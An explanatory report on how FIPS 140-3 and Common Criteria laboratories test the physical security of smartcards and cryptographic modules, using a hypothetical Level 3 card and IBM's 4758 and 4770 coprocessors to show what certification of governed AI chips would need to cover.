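# How deeply FIPS 140 and Common Criteria smartcard laboratories test physical security, and what governed AI chips would need

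## Two ways of certifying that hardware resists physical attack

Some chips have to keep secrets from the people who hold them. A thief must not be able to extract the key from a bank card, and a device that stores a government's encryption keys should protect them even after someone has taken it from the server room. Buyers can rarely judge this themselves, so they rely on certificates. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, meaning the hardware, software or firmware inside a defined boundary that performs cryptography. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard under which a laboratory evaluates a product against a stated set of security claims.

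The same problem is harder for AI hardware. A governed AI chip would be an AI accelerator with built-in mechanisms that report on or restrict its use, even against its owner's wishes. The likely attacker would be the owner, who would have the chip in a private building with nobody watching. A certificate's value against that owner would depend on how the laboratory had tested the chip, and FIPS and Common Criteria laboratories can run quite different tests.

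### Physical attacks and the defences against them

In a physical attack, the attacker measures the chip, disturbs it or cuts into it, rather than sending it malicious input as an ordinary hacker would.

An invasive attack opens the package and makes contact with the silicon or alters it, for example to read a signal off an internal wire. Such attacks are among the most expensive. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne 2016), a tutorial from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, priced equipment such as electron microscopes and focused ion beam machines (which cut and rewire circuits at microscopic scale) at $100,000 to $1 million. An attacker without the chip's layout could also expect to spend months or years on the work.

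A side-channel attack recovers secrets from the chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emission while it computes. Fault injection disturbs the chip, for example with a voltage glitch or a laser, so that it makes an exploitable error. Both are much cheaper than attacks that need an ion beam machine, so an attacker will usually try them first. Lomne put a voltage-glitching set-up at several thousand dollars and a laser or electromagnetic one at several tens of thousands, at 2016 prices. A laboratory that tests only how hard the casing is to open will miss both kinds of attack.

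Tamper evidence means that an attempt to open the device leaves visible traces, such as a torn seal. Tamper resistance means that the device is hard to get into, for example because hard resin surrounds the circuits. Tamper response means that the device reacts automatically when it detects tampering, usually by erasing its keys, which the standards call zeroisation. Tamper evidence helps only if someone other than the attacker inspects the device afterwards. A bank can arrange such inspections in its own server room, but nobody can count on them when the device's owner is the attacker.

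### Vendor, laboratory and certifier

Under FIPS 140-3, the vendor hires an independent laboratory accredited by the US National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. The laboratory tests the module and sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together. CMVP reviewers work from the laboratory's submission. NIST notes beside its list of modules under test that the CMVP has no detailed information about a module until that submission arrives. The laboratory must also pay a cost-recovery fee before the review can start, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. The reviewers then send comments to the laboratory and issue the validation once the two sides agree, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*.

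In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces and the security functions the developer claims it has. Developers often base the security target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a class of product such as passports. The developer then sends design documents and samples to a licensed laboratory, which reviews the documents, attacks the samples and writes a technical report. A certification body, traditionally a national agency, checks the report and issues the certificate.

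The vendor is the laboratory's customer in both systems. Under Common Criteria, according to Lomne, the developer pays the laboratory for the time it spends, while certification itself may be free, as it was in France. A laboratory known for being strict could lose business, and the main safeguard is the body that reviews its work. To strengthen that safeguard, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) forbids developers to assess their own products and requires laboratories and certification bodies to operate independently of each other. Certification bodies that work at the higher assurance level must also undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. For smartcards, the assessors also examine the laboratory and interview its evaluators about specific attack methods.

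### Checking a list and looking for a break

Conformance testing checks a product against a fixed list of requirements, each with a prescribed test. FIPS 140-3 works this way. ISO/IEC 19790 contains the requirements, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, specifies the evidence a vendor must supply and the procedure a laboratory must follow for each one. NIST says these methods are meant to make testing objective and consistent across laboratories. The advantages are that two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same module and that a government can run the system at scale. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* has over 1,000 active validated modules, and over 5,000 have been validated since the programme began.

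But a fixed list covers only the weaknesses its writers foresaw. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure" and leaves the remaining risk with whoever operates the module.

Vulnerability analysis is an open-ended search for ways to break a product, which the evaluator then tries. In the approach that Lomne describes, the laboratory gets the design documents and source code, and often works with samples whose secret key it already knows, which makes it much easier to see where the chip leaks. If an attack works, the evaluator gives it a score, called the attack potential, based on the time, expertise, knowledge, samples and equipment it took. The chip passes if every successful attack scores above a set threshold, so a chip that the laboratory broke can still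 be certified if breaking it was hard enough.

One of Lomne's training examples shows how different the two methods' results can be. The target is a chip's encryption engine with no countermeasures against side-channel attacks. An expert who has never seen it finds the leak and recovers the key in less than a day, and a competent technician can repeat the attack in less than an hour. Yet such an engine could encrypt every message correctly and pass a test that compared its output with the right answers. A requirements list can include side channels, and FIPS 140-3 has a section on non-invasive security, whose introduction NIST describes as the major change from FIPS 140-2. But the laboratory then tests for leakage by whatever metrics the CMVP has approved, so it can find only what those metrics detect.

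Vulnerability analysis has its own weakness, because a laboratory with better equipment or a more inventive team may break a chip that another laboratory passed. European rules address this partly by requiring a laboratory to demonstrate specific attack capabilities before it is licensed to evaluate smartcards at the highest levels. From here on, "smartcard laboratory" means one with such a licence. The European rules also rely on common scoring rules, which are set out in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The scoring rules draw on the experience of evaluators and the smartcard industry. ENISA issued the current version of the document in December 2025.

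Common Criteria evaluations include vulnerability analysis, but like FIPS 140 validations, they also involve conformance testing. Common Criteria sorts its assurance work into six classes, and by Lomne's account five of them check the product's conformity and only one, AVA, checks its security. Most of the paperwork therefore concerns whether the developer specified, documented and tested the product properly. How hard anyone tried to break the product depends on the grade within AVA, so the name of the standard on a certificate is a poor guide to the physical testing behind it.

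### The four FIPS levels

FIPS 140-3 has four security levels, and the text of the standard contains no physical requirements for any of them. It refers the reader to ISO/IEC 19790, which ISO sells. In outline, the physical requirements are these:

| Level | Physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, with no special protection against tampering |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show an attempt to get in |
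| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope around the module that detects penetration and triggers erasure, plus active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Each row describes features the module must have, but not the hours or money an attacker would need, which a Common Criteria attack score tries to estimate. NIST instead relates the levels to the module's surroundings. The original working group had in mind places as different as a guarded facility, an office and a completely unprotected location.

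A buyer also has to check more than a module's overall level. The standard sets four levels in each of eleven areas, and physical security is only one of those areas, along with others such as authentication and self-tests. A module can also consist purely of software, in which case the laboratory has no casing to examine. The label "FIPS validated" therefore doesn't show whether a module resists physical attack unless it comes with a level and a description of the module.

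### What a Common Criteria level covers

Common Criteria certificates usually state an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which measures the depth and rigour of the whole evaluation. EAL4, for instance, is officially described as "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", which is mostly about engineering discipline. Each level includes a separate grade for resistance to attackers, AVA_VAN, which runs from 1 to 5. Plain EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, which requires resistance to attackers with "enhanced-basic" attack potential. Smartcard chips have to reach AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade, which requires resistance to attackers with high attack potential.

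A developer can raise one component above the standard package and add a plus sign, so "EAL4+" may mean EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 or EAL4 with a better process for fixing flaws. The company atsec, which runs both evaluation laboratories and a certification body, equates AVA_VAN.4 with EAL5. By that measure, an EAL4+ smartcard with AVA_VAN.5 was tested against a stronger notional attacker than a plain EAL5 product, despite its lower EAL number. Lomne's list of typical levels in 2016 had smartcards at EAL4+ or EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5, and trusted platform modules (the chips that hold keys inside PCs) at EAL4+ with only AVA_VAN.4.

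European certificates can also be confusing. Under the European Commission's regulation, a certificate has an assurance level of "substantial" or "high", and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5. A product evaluated at AVA_VAN.3 can therefore be certified "high", even though its evaluators assumed an attacker two grades below the one that smartcards must withstand. atsec's certification body is authorised for the "high" level, but only up to AVA_VAN.4. The regulation also requires the official label to show the AVA_VAN grade, which is the relevant figure for physical security.

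The same regulation allows certification at the top grades, AVA_VAN.4 and 5, mainly in two technical domains. The first is smartcards and similar devices, where security depends on specialised chips. The second is hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals, where an enclosure protects several components. A product outside both domains needs either an officially listed protection profile that includes those grades or an exceptional approval from the national authority, which must also approve the evaluation method. The restriction exists because, without an agreed catalogue of attacks and an agreed way of scoring them, AVA_VAN.5 would not mean the same thing at different laboratories.

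Most types of product eligible for a Common Criteria certificate, from firewalls to operating systems, belong to neither domain. Their evaluators have little reason to put a chip under an ion beam, and the security target may exclude physical attacks entirely by assuming that the device sits in a protected room. Such assumptions can exclude large parts of a product from testing. In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University describes a certified network camera whose security target treated the network interface as trusted. The evaluators therefore probably did not test that interface.

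### The change of rules in 2026

Both systems changed over in 2026. For FIPS, NIST kept FIPS 140-2 modules on its active list through 21 September 2026, and they were then due to move to the historical list. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives 21 September in its text and 22 September in its timetable, both published before the change. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) treats the change as taking effect on the 21st. Federal agencies may keep using modules from the historical list in existing systems, but new systems need a FIPS 140-3 module, and one may not be available to buy. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, counted 285 modules in CMVP review and another 234 in laboratory testing.

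The September move changes a device's legal standing but not its hardware, so a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 module is as hard to open as it was before. NIST describes the major technical changes between FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 as few, so a FIPS 140-3 certificate is not in itself evidence of a much harder physical test.

In Europe, a single EU scheme called the EUCC has replaced the national Common Criteria schemes. ENISA says certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. According to atsec, the national schemes, including Germany's and Sweden's, have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. Private companies can now act as certification bodies, but they need authorisation from a national authority to certify at the "high" level. The European Commission notes that the scheme is voluntary. Countries outside the EU that belong to the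 international recognition arrangement for Common Criteria accept EUCC certificates under certain conditions.

The EUCC also sets rules for the period after certification, when many flaws surface. Bakhtina's team found that roughly six in ten of the vulnerabilities it matched to certified products other than smartcards were disclosed after certification. An EUCC certificate normally lasts no more than five years. If someone reports a flaw during that time, the holder must analyse it and, where the method applies, calculate the attack potential needed to exploit it. If only an attacker above the certified grade could exploit the flaw, it counts as residual and the certificate can stand. If an attacker within that grade could exploit it and the holder cannot fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. Flaws in silicon often fall into this second category because a software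 update cannot change a chip's circuitry.

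## A Level 3 module in a FIPS 140-3 laboratory

A hypothetical vendor makes a card that encrypts traffic between two data centres. Hard resin covers the card's cryptographic circuits, a metal case encloses the resin, and numbered seals run across the joints of the case. If someone lifts the lid, a switch causes the keys to be erased. The vendor wants a Level 3 rating for physical security and hires a FIPS laboratory.

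Level 3 requires the card to have a strong enclosure or hard coating, key erasure, and resistance to direct probing through any openings, according to AMD's primer *Physical Security*. The tamper sensors only have to guard the covers and doors, so an attacker who goes through the wall of the case might never trigger them.

Before testing starts, the laboratory and the vendor must agree in writing on exactly what the laboratory will test, including the card's configuration and its surroundings. This rule comes from NIST Handbook 150-17, which contains the accreditation requirements for FIPS laboratories. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) updated the handbook.

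### How a requirement becomes a test

The laboratory works from ISO/IEC 24759, which turns every requirement into a short series of numbered entries, explained in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). The first is an assertion (AS), a statement that must be true of the module, copied word for word from ISO/IEC 19790. The vendor evidence (VE) comes next and is the documentation or information that the vendor must supply. The test evidence (TE) comes last and, despite its name, is a set of instructions for the tester.

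Related entries share a number, so assertion AS02.24 leads to tests TE02.24.01 and TE02.24.02. The first two digits identify the area of the standard, the next two the requirement and the last two the individual test. Physical security is area 7, so its entries begin with AS07, VE07 and TE07.

The card's seals must show tampering, and at Level 3 each seal must also be uniquely identifiable, as atsec (2024) notes in its comparison of the two versions of FIPS 140. The vendor supplies documents that describe the seals and where they go. The tester checks the card against these documents and then tries to defeat the seals. Numbering can reveal that a seal has been destroyed and replaced with a new one of the same make, but only if someone has recorded the original numbers and later checks them.

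The resin has to meet the requirement for a strong enclosure or a hard coating. The vendor documents the material, and the tester tries to get through it. "Hard" could mean almost anything, from resisting a fingernail to resisting a milling machine, so the result depends on how much force the tester is allowed to use.

The CMVP settles such questions. The assertions are fixed quotations from the ISO standard, but under NIST Special Publication 800-140 the CMVP may change, add or delete vendor evidence and test evidence. The CMVP also publishes implementation guidance, a collection of rulings on how to read particular requirements. The two governments can therefore make a physical test harder or easier without changing the requirement, and a buyer who reads only the ISO standard will not know how hard the laboratory tried to open the card.

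The CMVP's manual of May 2025 ties FIPS 140-3 to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 24759. ISO has since published 2025 editions of both, after five years of feedback from laboratories, vendors and others, according to atsec's *The publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025*. The CMVP decides which edition applies, so the new editions don't change what a FIPS laboratory does unless the CMVP adopts them.

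### Lifting a seal and breaking a coating

Guidance item 7.3.A requires testers to try to lift seals by creative chemical, mechanical and thermal means. The design fails if they can remove a seal and put it back without visible traces. This is closer to a real attack than the word "conformance" suggests. The guidance sets a goal but leaves the method to the tester, so someone with years of experience with adhesives may defeat a seal that a novice could not.

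However, the same item forbids the tester from adding new material to hide the traces. A seal therefore passes even if a little fresh material would cover the mark left by lifting it. The rule makes sense for consistency, since verdicts would otherwise depend on the tester's skill at restoration, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it. A pass shows that lifting the seal leaves a mark, but not whether an inspector would notice a careful repair.

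Item 7.3.B covers hard coatings. Testers subject the resin to "moderately aggressive" prying, piercing and flexing, but drilling and grinding are out of scope. This is a severe limit because drills and grinders are cheap and easy to buy. The test shows that someone with hand tools and limited patience will probably not reach the circuits. It does not measure how long the resin would withstand power tools, or whether the circuits underneath would survive them.

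Both rulings appear to be current. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists changes to the guidance from its first release in September 2020 to the version of 20 November 2026, and neither 7.3.A nor 7.3.B is among the revised items. Over the same period, NIST repeatedly revised its guidance on algorithms and self-tests, changing one item on self-tests for cryptographic algorithms at least ten times.

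The tester also has to check the lid switch. NIST's *Allowed Test Methods* permits the use of a test harness or a modified version of the module to provoke an error, but forbids changes to the code or circuitry that produces the response under test. The laboratory could therefore wire up the card to see whether opening the lid erases the keys, but it could not alter the switch or the erasure circuit.

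Vendors often sell a card in several versions, and repeating every physical test on each version costs money. The CMVP lets vendors argue that certain differences don't matter. NIST gives the example of a module that comes with either a 500-gigabyte or a 1-terabyte hard disk, where the number of platters affects capacity but not security. But in conference slides on a planned ruling about equivalent hardware, Morris and French wrote that the ruling would not exempt laboratories from physical testing at Level 2 or above. If two modules differed physically, the laboratory would still have to examine each one for features such as opacity and tamper evidence.

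In September 2025 NIST added item 7.A, "Reusability of Physical Security Test Evidence", which covers when a laboratory can rely on physical tests it has already done. Reuse is reasonable where two cards share a case, a resin and a seal. But it means a buyer cannot assume that someone attacked the exact model on the certificate, because the evidence may come from a related model.

### Heat, cold and voltage

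Electronics can misbehave outside the temperatures and voltages they were designed for, and an attacker can exploit this. Under FIPS 140-3, a Level 3 vendor can address the problem in two ways.

A module with environmental failure protection has sensors that monitor its temperature and supply voltage, and it shuts down or erases its keys when either leaves the normal range. Environmental failure testing does not require these sensors. The laboratory takes the module outside its normal range and checks that it remains secure. For our card, the laboratory would use a temperature chamber and a variable power supply, both of which it must have available to be accredited for Level 3 work.

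Sensors are worth more to a buyer than testing, because a card that has them can still react to abnormal conditions years later in someone else's building. A card that passed by testing may be unable to detect those conditions, and the evidence for its safety is that samples behaved well under the conditions the laboratory tried. Level 4 makes the protective circuits compulsory.

Level 4 also adds protection against fault injection, which atsec does not list among the requirements for Level 3. A Level 3 laboratory can therefore complete its environmental tests without trying a voltage glitch, one of the cheaper physical attacks. A glitch is a disturbance short enough to corrupt one operation while the chip keeps running, and sensors that detect a slow drift in voltage may be too slow to detect a glitch.

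The CMVP's rules on test methods include "operational fault induction", which is a functional check despite sounding like an attack. The tester deliberately causes an error to see whether the module enters its error state properly, not to extract a key. The tester may use an emulator or simulator to do this, alongside a review of the source code.

On 20 November 2026 NIST published guidance item 7.4.A, "Environmental Testing". The letter A marks it as the first item on that part of the standard, six years after the guidance was first released. Laboratories that tested modules before then had to rely on their own reading of the ISO text, so older environmental results may be less comparable than results for seals and coatings.

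### The testers and their tools

The CMVP's list of suggested tools for physical testing includes knives, a rotary tool, dental picks, a heat gun and an oscilloscope. An electronics repair shop would have most of the tools on the list. In December 2024 the CMVP added text on calibration to this part of its manual.

Handbook 150-17 specifies what a laboratory needs in order to be accredited, and the equipment grows with the security level:

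| Work | Equipment the handbook requires |
|---|---|
| All hardware levels | Tools to remove enclosures, coatings and labels, test locks and cover switches, and probe through openings; a digital camera with flash and close-up focus |
| Added for Levels 3 and 4 | Variable power supply, temperature chamber, oscilloscope or logic analyser |
| Added for Level 4 | Drilling and milling tools for enclosures, tools to test a tamper-detecting envelope, solvents to remove coatings |

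The handbook also calls for a shielded box and for equipment that detects voltage changes or electromagnetic emissions for side-channel analysis. Phones do not count as cameras. A laboratory may rent or lease the more expensive items. It may also temporarily do physical tests elsewhere, such as at a university laboratory or the vendor's site.

The list does not include a focused ion beam, electron microscope or laser. A laboratory could own them, but accreditation for FIPS testing does not require them. This fits the tests described above, because if drilling through resin is out of scope at Level 3, the tester will not reach the silicon and does not need a machine to rewire it.

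A laboratory must have at least two certified testers at all times, and a certified tester must perform or supervise every test. Certification depends entirely on an exam, which an outside organisation runs and testers retake every four years. Physical security is one of the exam's six subjects, alongside topics such as key management and self-tests. The exam can show that testers know the rules, but it is a poor measure of whether they can lift a seal.

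The proficiency artefact described in the handbook is a better measure of practical skill. It is a cryptographic module that the CMVP builds and gives to a new laboratory at the end of its first on-site assessment. The laboratory tests it as though a vendor had submitted it, and decides how long to take. The design and documents may be deliberately incomplete or noncompliant, and the laboratory has to notice, ask the right questions and write a proper report. The CMVP can choose to send another artefact later.

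This exercise is sensible and tests the whole job, including correspondence with the vendor, but it is meant to show that the laboratory can apply the standard correctly to a real module. Finding the planted faults requires recognising where a module departs from known requirements, so a laboratory could find them all without any experience of attacking a well-made chip.

Once a laboratory is accredited, the CMVP judges it mainly by its paperwork. The laboratory must submit at least three test reports in each two-year period, and at least one each year. Reviewers also assign points for problems such as poor-quality reports, and a laboratory that receives 12 or more points in two years loses its accreditation for module testing until it corrects the problems. This system should catch careless work, but it is less likely to catch a tester who gave up on a seal too early, because the report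 would describe a seal that held.

### Side channels

An attacker who has our card can also measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions while it encrypts, without touching the seals or the resin. On paper, FIPS 140-3 covers these non-invasive attacks. The summary table in atsec (2019) lists documentation of defences against them at Levels 1 and 2, and testing of those defences at Levels 3 and 4. NIST's accreditation programme has a separate scope for this work, and according to the handbook, its testers should know timing attacks, power analysis and the pass or fail metrics.

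Judging by the published guidance, the CMVP does not yet appear to require a leakage test. ISO/IEC 19790 leaves the metrics to the validation authority, and the CMVP would publish them in Special Publication 800-140F. Until the CMVP defines them, its guidance item 12.A places side-channel defences under another part of the standard, "mitigation of other attacks". At Level 3, that part requires the vendor to document which attacks the module is designed to mitigate, but does not prescribe a leakage measurement. NIST issued item 12.A in May 2021 and, according to its change log, had not revised it as of 20 November 2026.

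So a Level 3 certificate is no evidence that anyone measured the module's leakage. The vendor may have built excellent countermeasures, and the laboratory may be able to test them, but the certificate requires neither. That is a serious omission for a device that an attacker may possess, because an unprotected encryption engine like Lomne's could sit under resin hard enough to pass.

Lawlor (2025), in a talk for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, predicted more demand for resistance to side channels and fault injection, especially at the higher security levels. The obvious test to use is ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard written for this purpose, but it has drawn strong criticism.

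For symmetric ciphers such as AES, ISO/IEC 17825 uses a statistical method called test vector leakage assessment. The tester records the module's power use many times with a fixed input and many times with random inputs, then compares the two groups' averages at every instant of the recording. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the power use depends on the data, and the module leaks. The method suits a conformance scheme because the tester does not have to invent an attack or recover a key.

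The comparison uses a t-statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Suppose the tester makes n recordings, split equally between the groups, with the same noise level s in both. If the true difference between the averages is d, then

t ≈ (d / s) × √n / 2

A common threshold for reporting a leak is 4.5. With 10,000 recordings, the test will typically reach that threshold only if d is at least 9% of the noise. With a million recordings, 0.9% is enough. A module whose leak is 2% of the noise would therefore probably pass the shorter test and fail the longer one, and an attacker with enough time can collect a million recordings.

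False alarms are a problem too. A single comparison exceeds 4.5 by chance about seven times in a million. But one recording may contain 100,000 instants, and if they were independent, a module with no leak would have roughly an even chance of crossing the threshold at least once. Testers can reduce false alarms by repeating the measurement and counting only crossings that recur at the same instant, though this also makes faint leaks easier to miss.

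In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (2019), Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald examined the 2016 edition of the standard on these grounds and found serious statistical problems in how it adapted the original method. They also questioned whether leakage detection alone can establish that a device is secure, since a detected leak may be useless to an attacker and a clean result may only mean that the test was too weak. They recommended better statistical design, including choosing the sample size based on the smallest leak the tester needs to find, and more careful reporting of what a pass means.

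ISO published a second edition of the standard in 2024. Even a statistically sound version would not resolve the second objection. Detection tests show whether a module leaks in a particular way under particular conditions, but a buyer wants to know how much work it would take to steal the key. If the CMVP adopts the standard, Level 3 modules will face a real leakage test for the first time. That would be a clear improvement, but it would still be a fixed test with a fixed limit on the number of measurements.

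### The report and the review

The laboratory records each test result in its report under the test's number. The handbook requires enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and get consistent results, and a record of the tools used for the physical work. A second person or team inside the laboratory must check the report's technical quality before the laboratory sends it out.

The CMVP's reviewers can ask why a photograph shows a gap beside a seal or why the tester chose one method over another, but they judge an account of the physical test. The quality of the attack on the seal therefore depends heavily on the laboratory.

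Facing a long queue, the CMVP also introduced interim validations, provisional certificates that vendors could get sooner, with less than the normal review. According to atsec's *FIPS newsletter* (2025), these first appeared in the management manual in December 2024. The CMVP has since returned to its normal process, and atsec's *cryptographic algorithms* page carried a final call for interim submissions. An interim certificate relies even more on the laboratory's own work, so a buyer who cares about physical security should check which kind a module has.

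NIST also wants to automate parts of the review. A project described in NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* sorts test entries into classes so that software can pick out those relevant to a given module and handle the evidence in a structured form. The project left out the physical security tests because of their nature. Software cannot judge, for example, whether a tester tried hard enough to peel off a label.

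### How far the test is a checklist

It is mostly fair to call the Level 3 test a checklist. If the tester thinks of a good attack that is out of scope, such as drilling through the resin, it has no effect on the verdict. The handbook lets the laboratory change a test method only with the vendor's approval, which gives the vendor a say in how its own product is tested. The laboratory must also inform the validation programme and identify the change in its report.

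The result also doesn't measure how much effort an attack would take. If one card's resin barely survives the prying and another's shows no mark, both cards pass and their certificates look the same.

The physical tests leave more to the tester's judgement than a checklist would. Testers decide which means to try on a seal, how much force counts as moderately aggressive and whether a faint mark is visible enough to count as evidence of tampering. The handbook requires written procedures for interpreting observations, which are meant to keep these judgements consistent. Even so, two laboratories are more likely to disagree about a seal than about whether an encryption algorithm gives the right answer.

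Defenders of the system can point out that before the CMVP began in 1995, each government office had to assess encryption products for itself, without standard requirements, and vendors had to satisfy each office separately. Now one set of tests serves them all. A single module may end up inside hundreds of products, so the cost of testing it is spread across them. Because the tools are cheap and the methods public, many laboratories can do the work, which would be impossible if every module needed a team of chip specialists and a million-dollar microscope.

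Level 3 testing is good value where the main dangers are poor design, careless manufacture and a thief who has only a short time with the card. The buyer learns that the vendor included the expected protections and that they survived a modest attempt to defeat them. The testing is much worse value where the attacker owns the card and can take it to a workshop, because the limits that keep the test cheap and repeatable also exclude the first things such an attacker would try.

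## IBM's cryptographic coprocessors at FIPS Level 4

IBM's 4758 cryptographic coprocessor was a card that plugged into a server and handled its encryption, mostly for banks. IBM built it to resist attackers who have the device in private and can use tools on it. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999), written by members of the IBM team behind the card, says these attackers might even include the end user of the application running on it. The 4758 was the first device to pass at Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the version of the standard then in force. IBM has since released several successors, and the family is a well-documented example of the strongest physical test that FIPS 140 offers.

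### Mesh, shielding and memory

Many earlier security modules relied on a block of hard resin to protect their chips. Anderson (2020) writes in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that an attacker who had even a short time alone with such a module could scrape the resin away with a knife and reach the chips. The scraping was supposed to wreck the components, but a patient attacker could avoid damaging them.

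IBM therefore wrapped the 4758's electronics in a sensing mesh, a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag paths of conductive material. A cut through the sheet should break at least one path, and a circuit inside the card treats the break as an attack. The resin around the sheet is chemically similar to it, so removing the resin is likely to damage the sheet. The similarity also makes the paths hard to find, let alone bypass.

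The mesh was hard to make. Weingart (1999) noted in *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor* that Level 4 needed a new type of membrane because older designs were not good enough or could not be manufactured. Smith and colleagues found that learning to build the package on a production line was at least as complex as designing it.

Solid aluminium shielding inside the mesh and a filter on the power supply weaken the signals that an attacker could measure from outside. If the shielding were outside the mesh, an attacker could cut a slot in it that would act as an antenna.

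The card stores its keys in static memory, which a battery powers when the server is off. To erase the keys, the card cuts power to the memory and connects the memory's power line to ground. The designers chose this method because they could not guarantee that a card under attack would have enough energy left to overwrite the keys.

Static memory doesn't always lose its contents when the power goes off, though. One security module had run for years on the same master keys, and Anderson reports that about 90% of the relevant bits came back when it was switched on again. Cold also preserves the contents without power, for several seconds below about −20°C and for minutes at liquid nitrogen temperature. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), the 4758 erased its keys if it began to get too cold. It also had a radiation sensor, because X-rays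 can have a similar effect on memory.

IBM's current card, the 4770, has the same kind of protection. In its security policy, the public document that describes a validated module, IBM (2023) distinguishes between moderate problems, which make the card stop until conditions return to normal, and serious ones, which make it erase its keys:

| Condition | Card stops but keeps its keys | Card erases its keys |
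|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 0°C or above 83°C | Below −38°C, above 90°C or changing too fast |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | – | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Mesh | – | Any penetration the card detects |

Erasure takes less than a millisecond. The card never works again, because it cannot finish starting up without the erased secrets. An AI chip enclosed in a similar mesh could work the same way, so an owner who broke in would permanently disable the chip instead of removing its restrictions.

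Accidents can also trigger the protection and destroy a card. Anderson notes that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, which is just past the 4770's limit, and that his group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. The protection also has to work while the card is in storage. IBM described the 4758 as tamper-protected for life from the moment it left the factory vault, so a flat battery has the same result as an attack.

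### What the laboratory must try

According to AMD, Level 4 extends the tamper sensors from the covers and doors to the entire enclosure, so the tester can attack from any side. In 2000 IBM introduced two versions of its follow-on card, the Model 2 with base firmware validated at Level 4 and the Model 23 with base firmware validated at Level 3 (IBM, 2007). The Model 23 relied mainly on a contact under the cover instead of a mesh.

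The tester also has much more freedom at Level 4. Under FIPS 140-1, Smith and colleagues wrote, "the physical security must resist any attack the evaluation laboratory attempts". They expected the laboratory to try as many attacks as it could. Level 4 testing is much closer to vulnerability analysis than the Level 3 coating test, which rules out drilling.

Taken literally, Level 4's requirement to detect "any attack" covered every hole, however small. But a fine enough drill could pass between the paths of any mesh, so IBM, the laboratory and NIST negotiated how large a hole could go undetected, based on the best drilling technology of the time. Smith and colleagues don't give the size. They recommended that the next version of the standard include a fixed limit, along with any special conditions, such as whether the drill conducts electricity.

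The request for a published limit was right. Without one, the vendor helps set the test its own product must pass, and the buyer cannot see what was agreed. A limit based on the best drills of the 1990s also becomes less demanding as drills improve.

The IBM account gives no minimum time or budget for the laboratory's attack, and the drills, solvents and other Level 4 tools on NIST's equipment list are only a minimum. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a Level 4 certificate how long the laboratory spent attacking the mesh.

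The laboratory must also test how the card reacts to abnormal temperatures and voltages. Under FIPS 140-1, even a Level 4 vendor could leave out sensors for these conditions and have the laboratory test the device exhaustively instead. IBM's team decided that exhaustive testing was not feasible for their card, and probably not for any device with more than one complex component. FIPS 140-3 no longer lets Level 4 vendors substitute testing for sensors.

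The 4770's hardness tests took place at −42°C and 93°C, both just outside the range in which the card keeps its keys. An attacker might try to make the resin brittle by chilling it or soften it by heating it, but the card should erase its keys before reaching either temperature.

The 4770's certificate is for FIPS 140-2, so it doesn't show that the card meets FIPS 140-3's Level 4 requirement for protection against fault injection. The certificate also lists "mitigation of other attacks", which would cover power analysis, as not applicable. The shielding, filter and voltage sensors should make glitches and power measurements harder, but the certificate doesn't show how well they work. In 1999, Smith and colleagues had already asked for a clear rule on power analysis.

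They also thought that Level 3 was too weak and that Level 4 might be too expensive for less valuable applications. They proposed a level in between, with a mesh that could miss holes 10 to 100 times larger. According to Anderson, the gap arose because an earlier proposal by IBM engineers had six levels, and the government adopted only the first three and the sixth. Many of the better commercial products have aimed for a level of security between Levels 3 and 4, but there is no certificate for it.

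### Keys leaked through the programming interface

From 2000 to 2005, Anderson and his students at Cambridge put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758. They never worked out how to attack its hardware, but they found another way to break it.

Most of the card's users ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a banking application that let the server send requests to the card. Mike Bond and Anderson found that a programmer with access to the server could send a series of commands that made the card leak PINs or keys. The mesh could not detect this attack because it didn't require touching the card. The University of Cambridge page from November 2001 introduces an account of how to extract an encryption key from a 4758, but describes the card as physically "pretty secure", with no known attack.

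The flaws came largely from older devices with which CCA had to remain compatible. Anderson considered most other security modules worse. Banks often responded by restricting access to the modules, and some firms sell firewalls to protect them from malicious commands.

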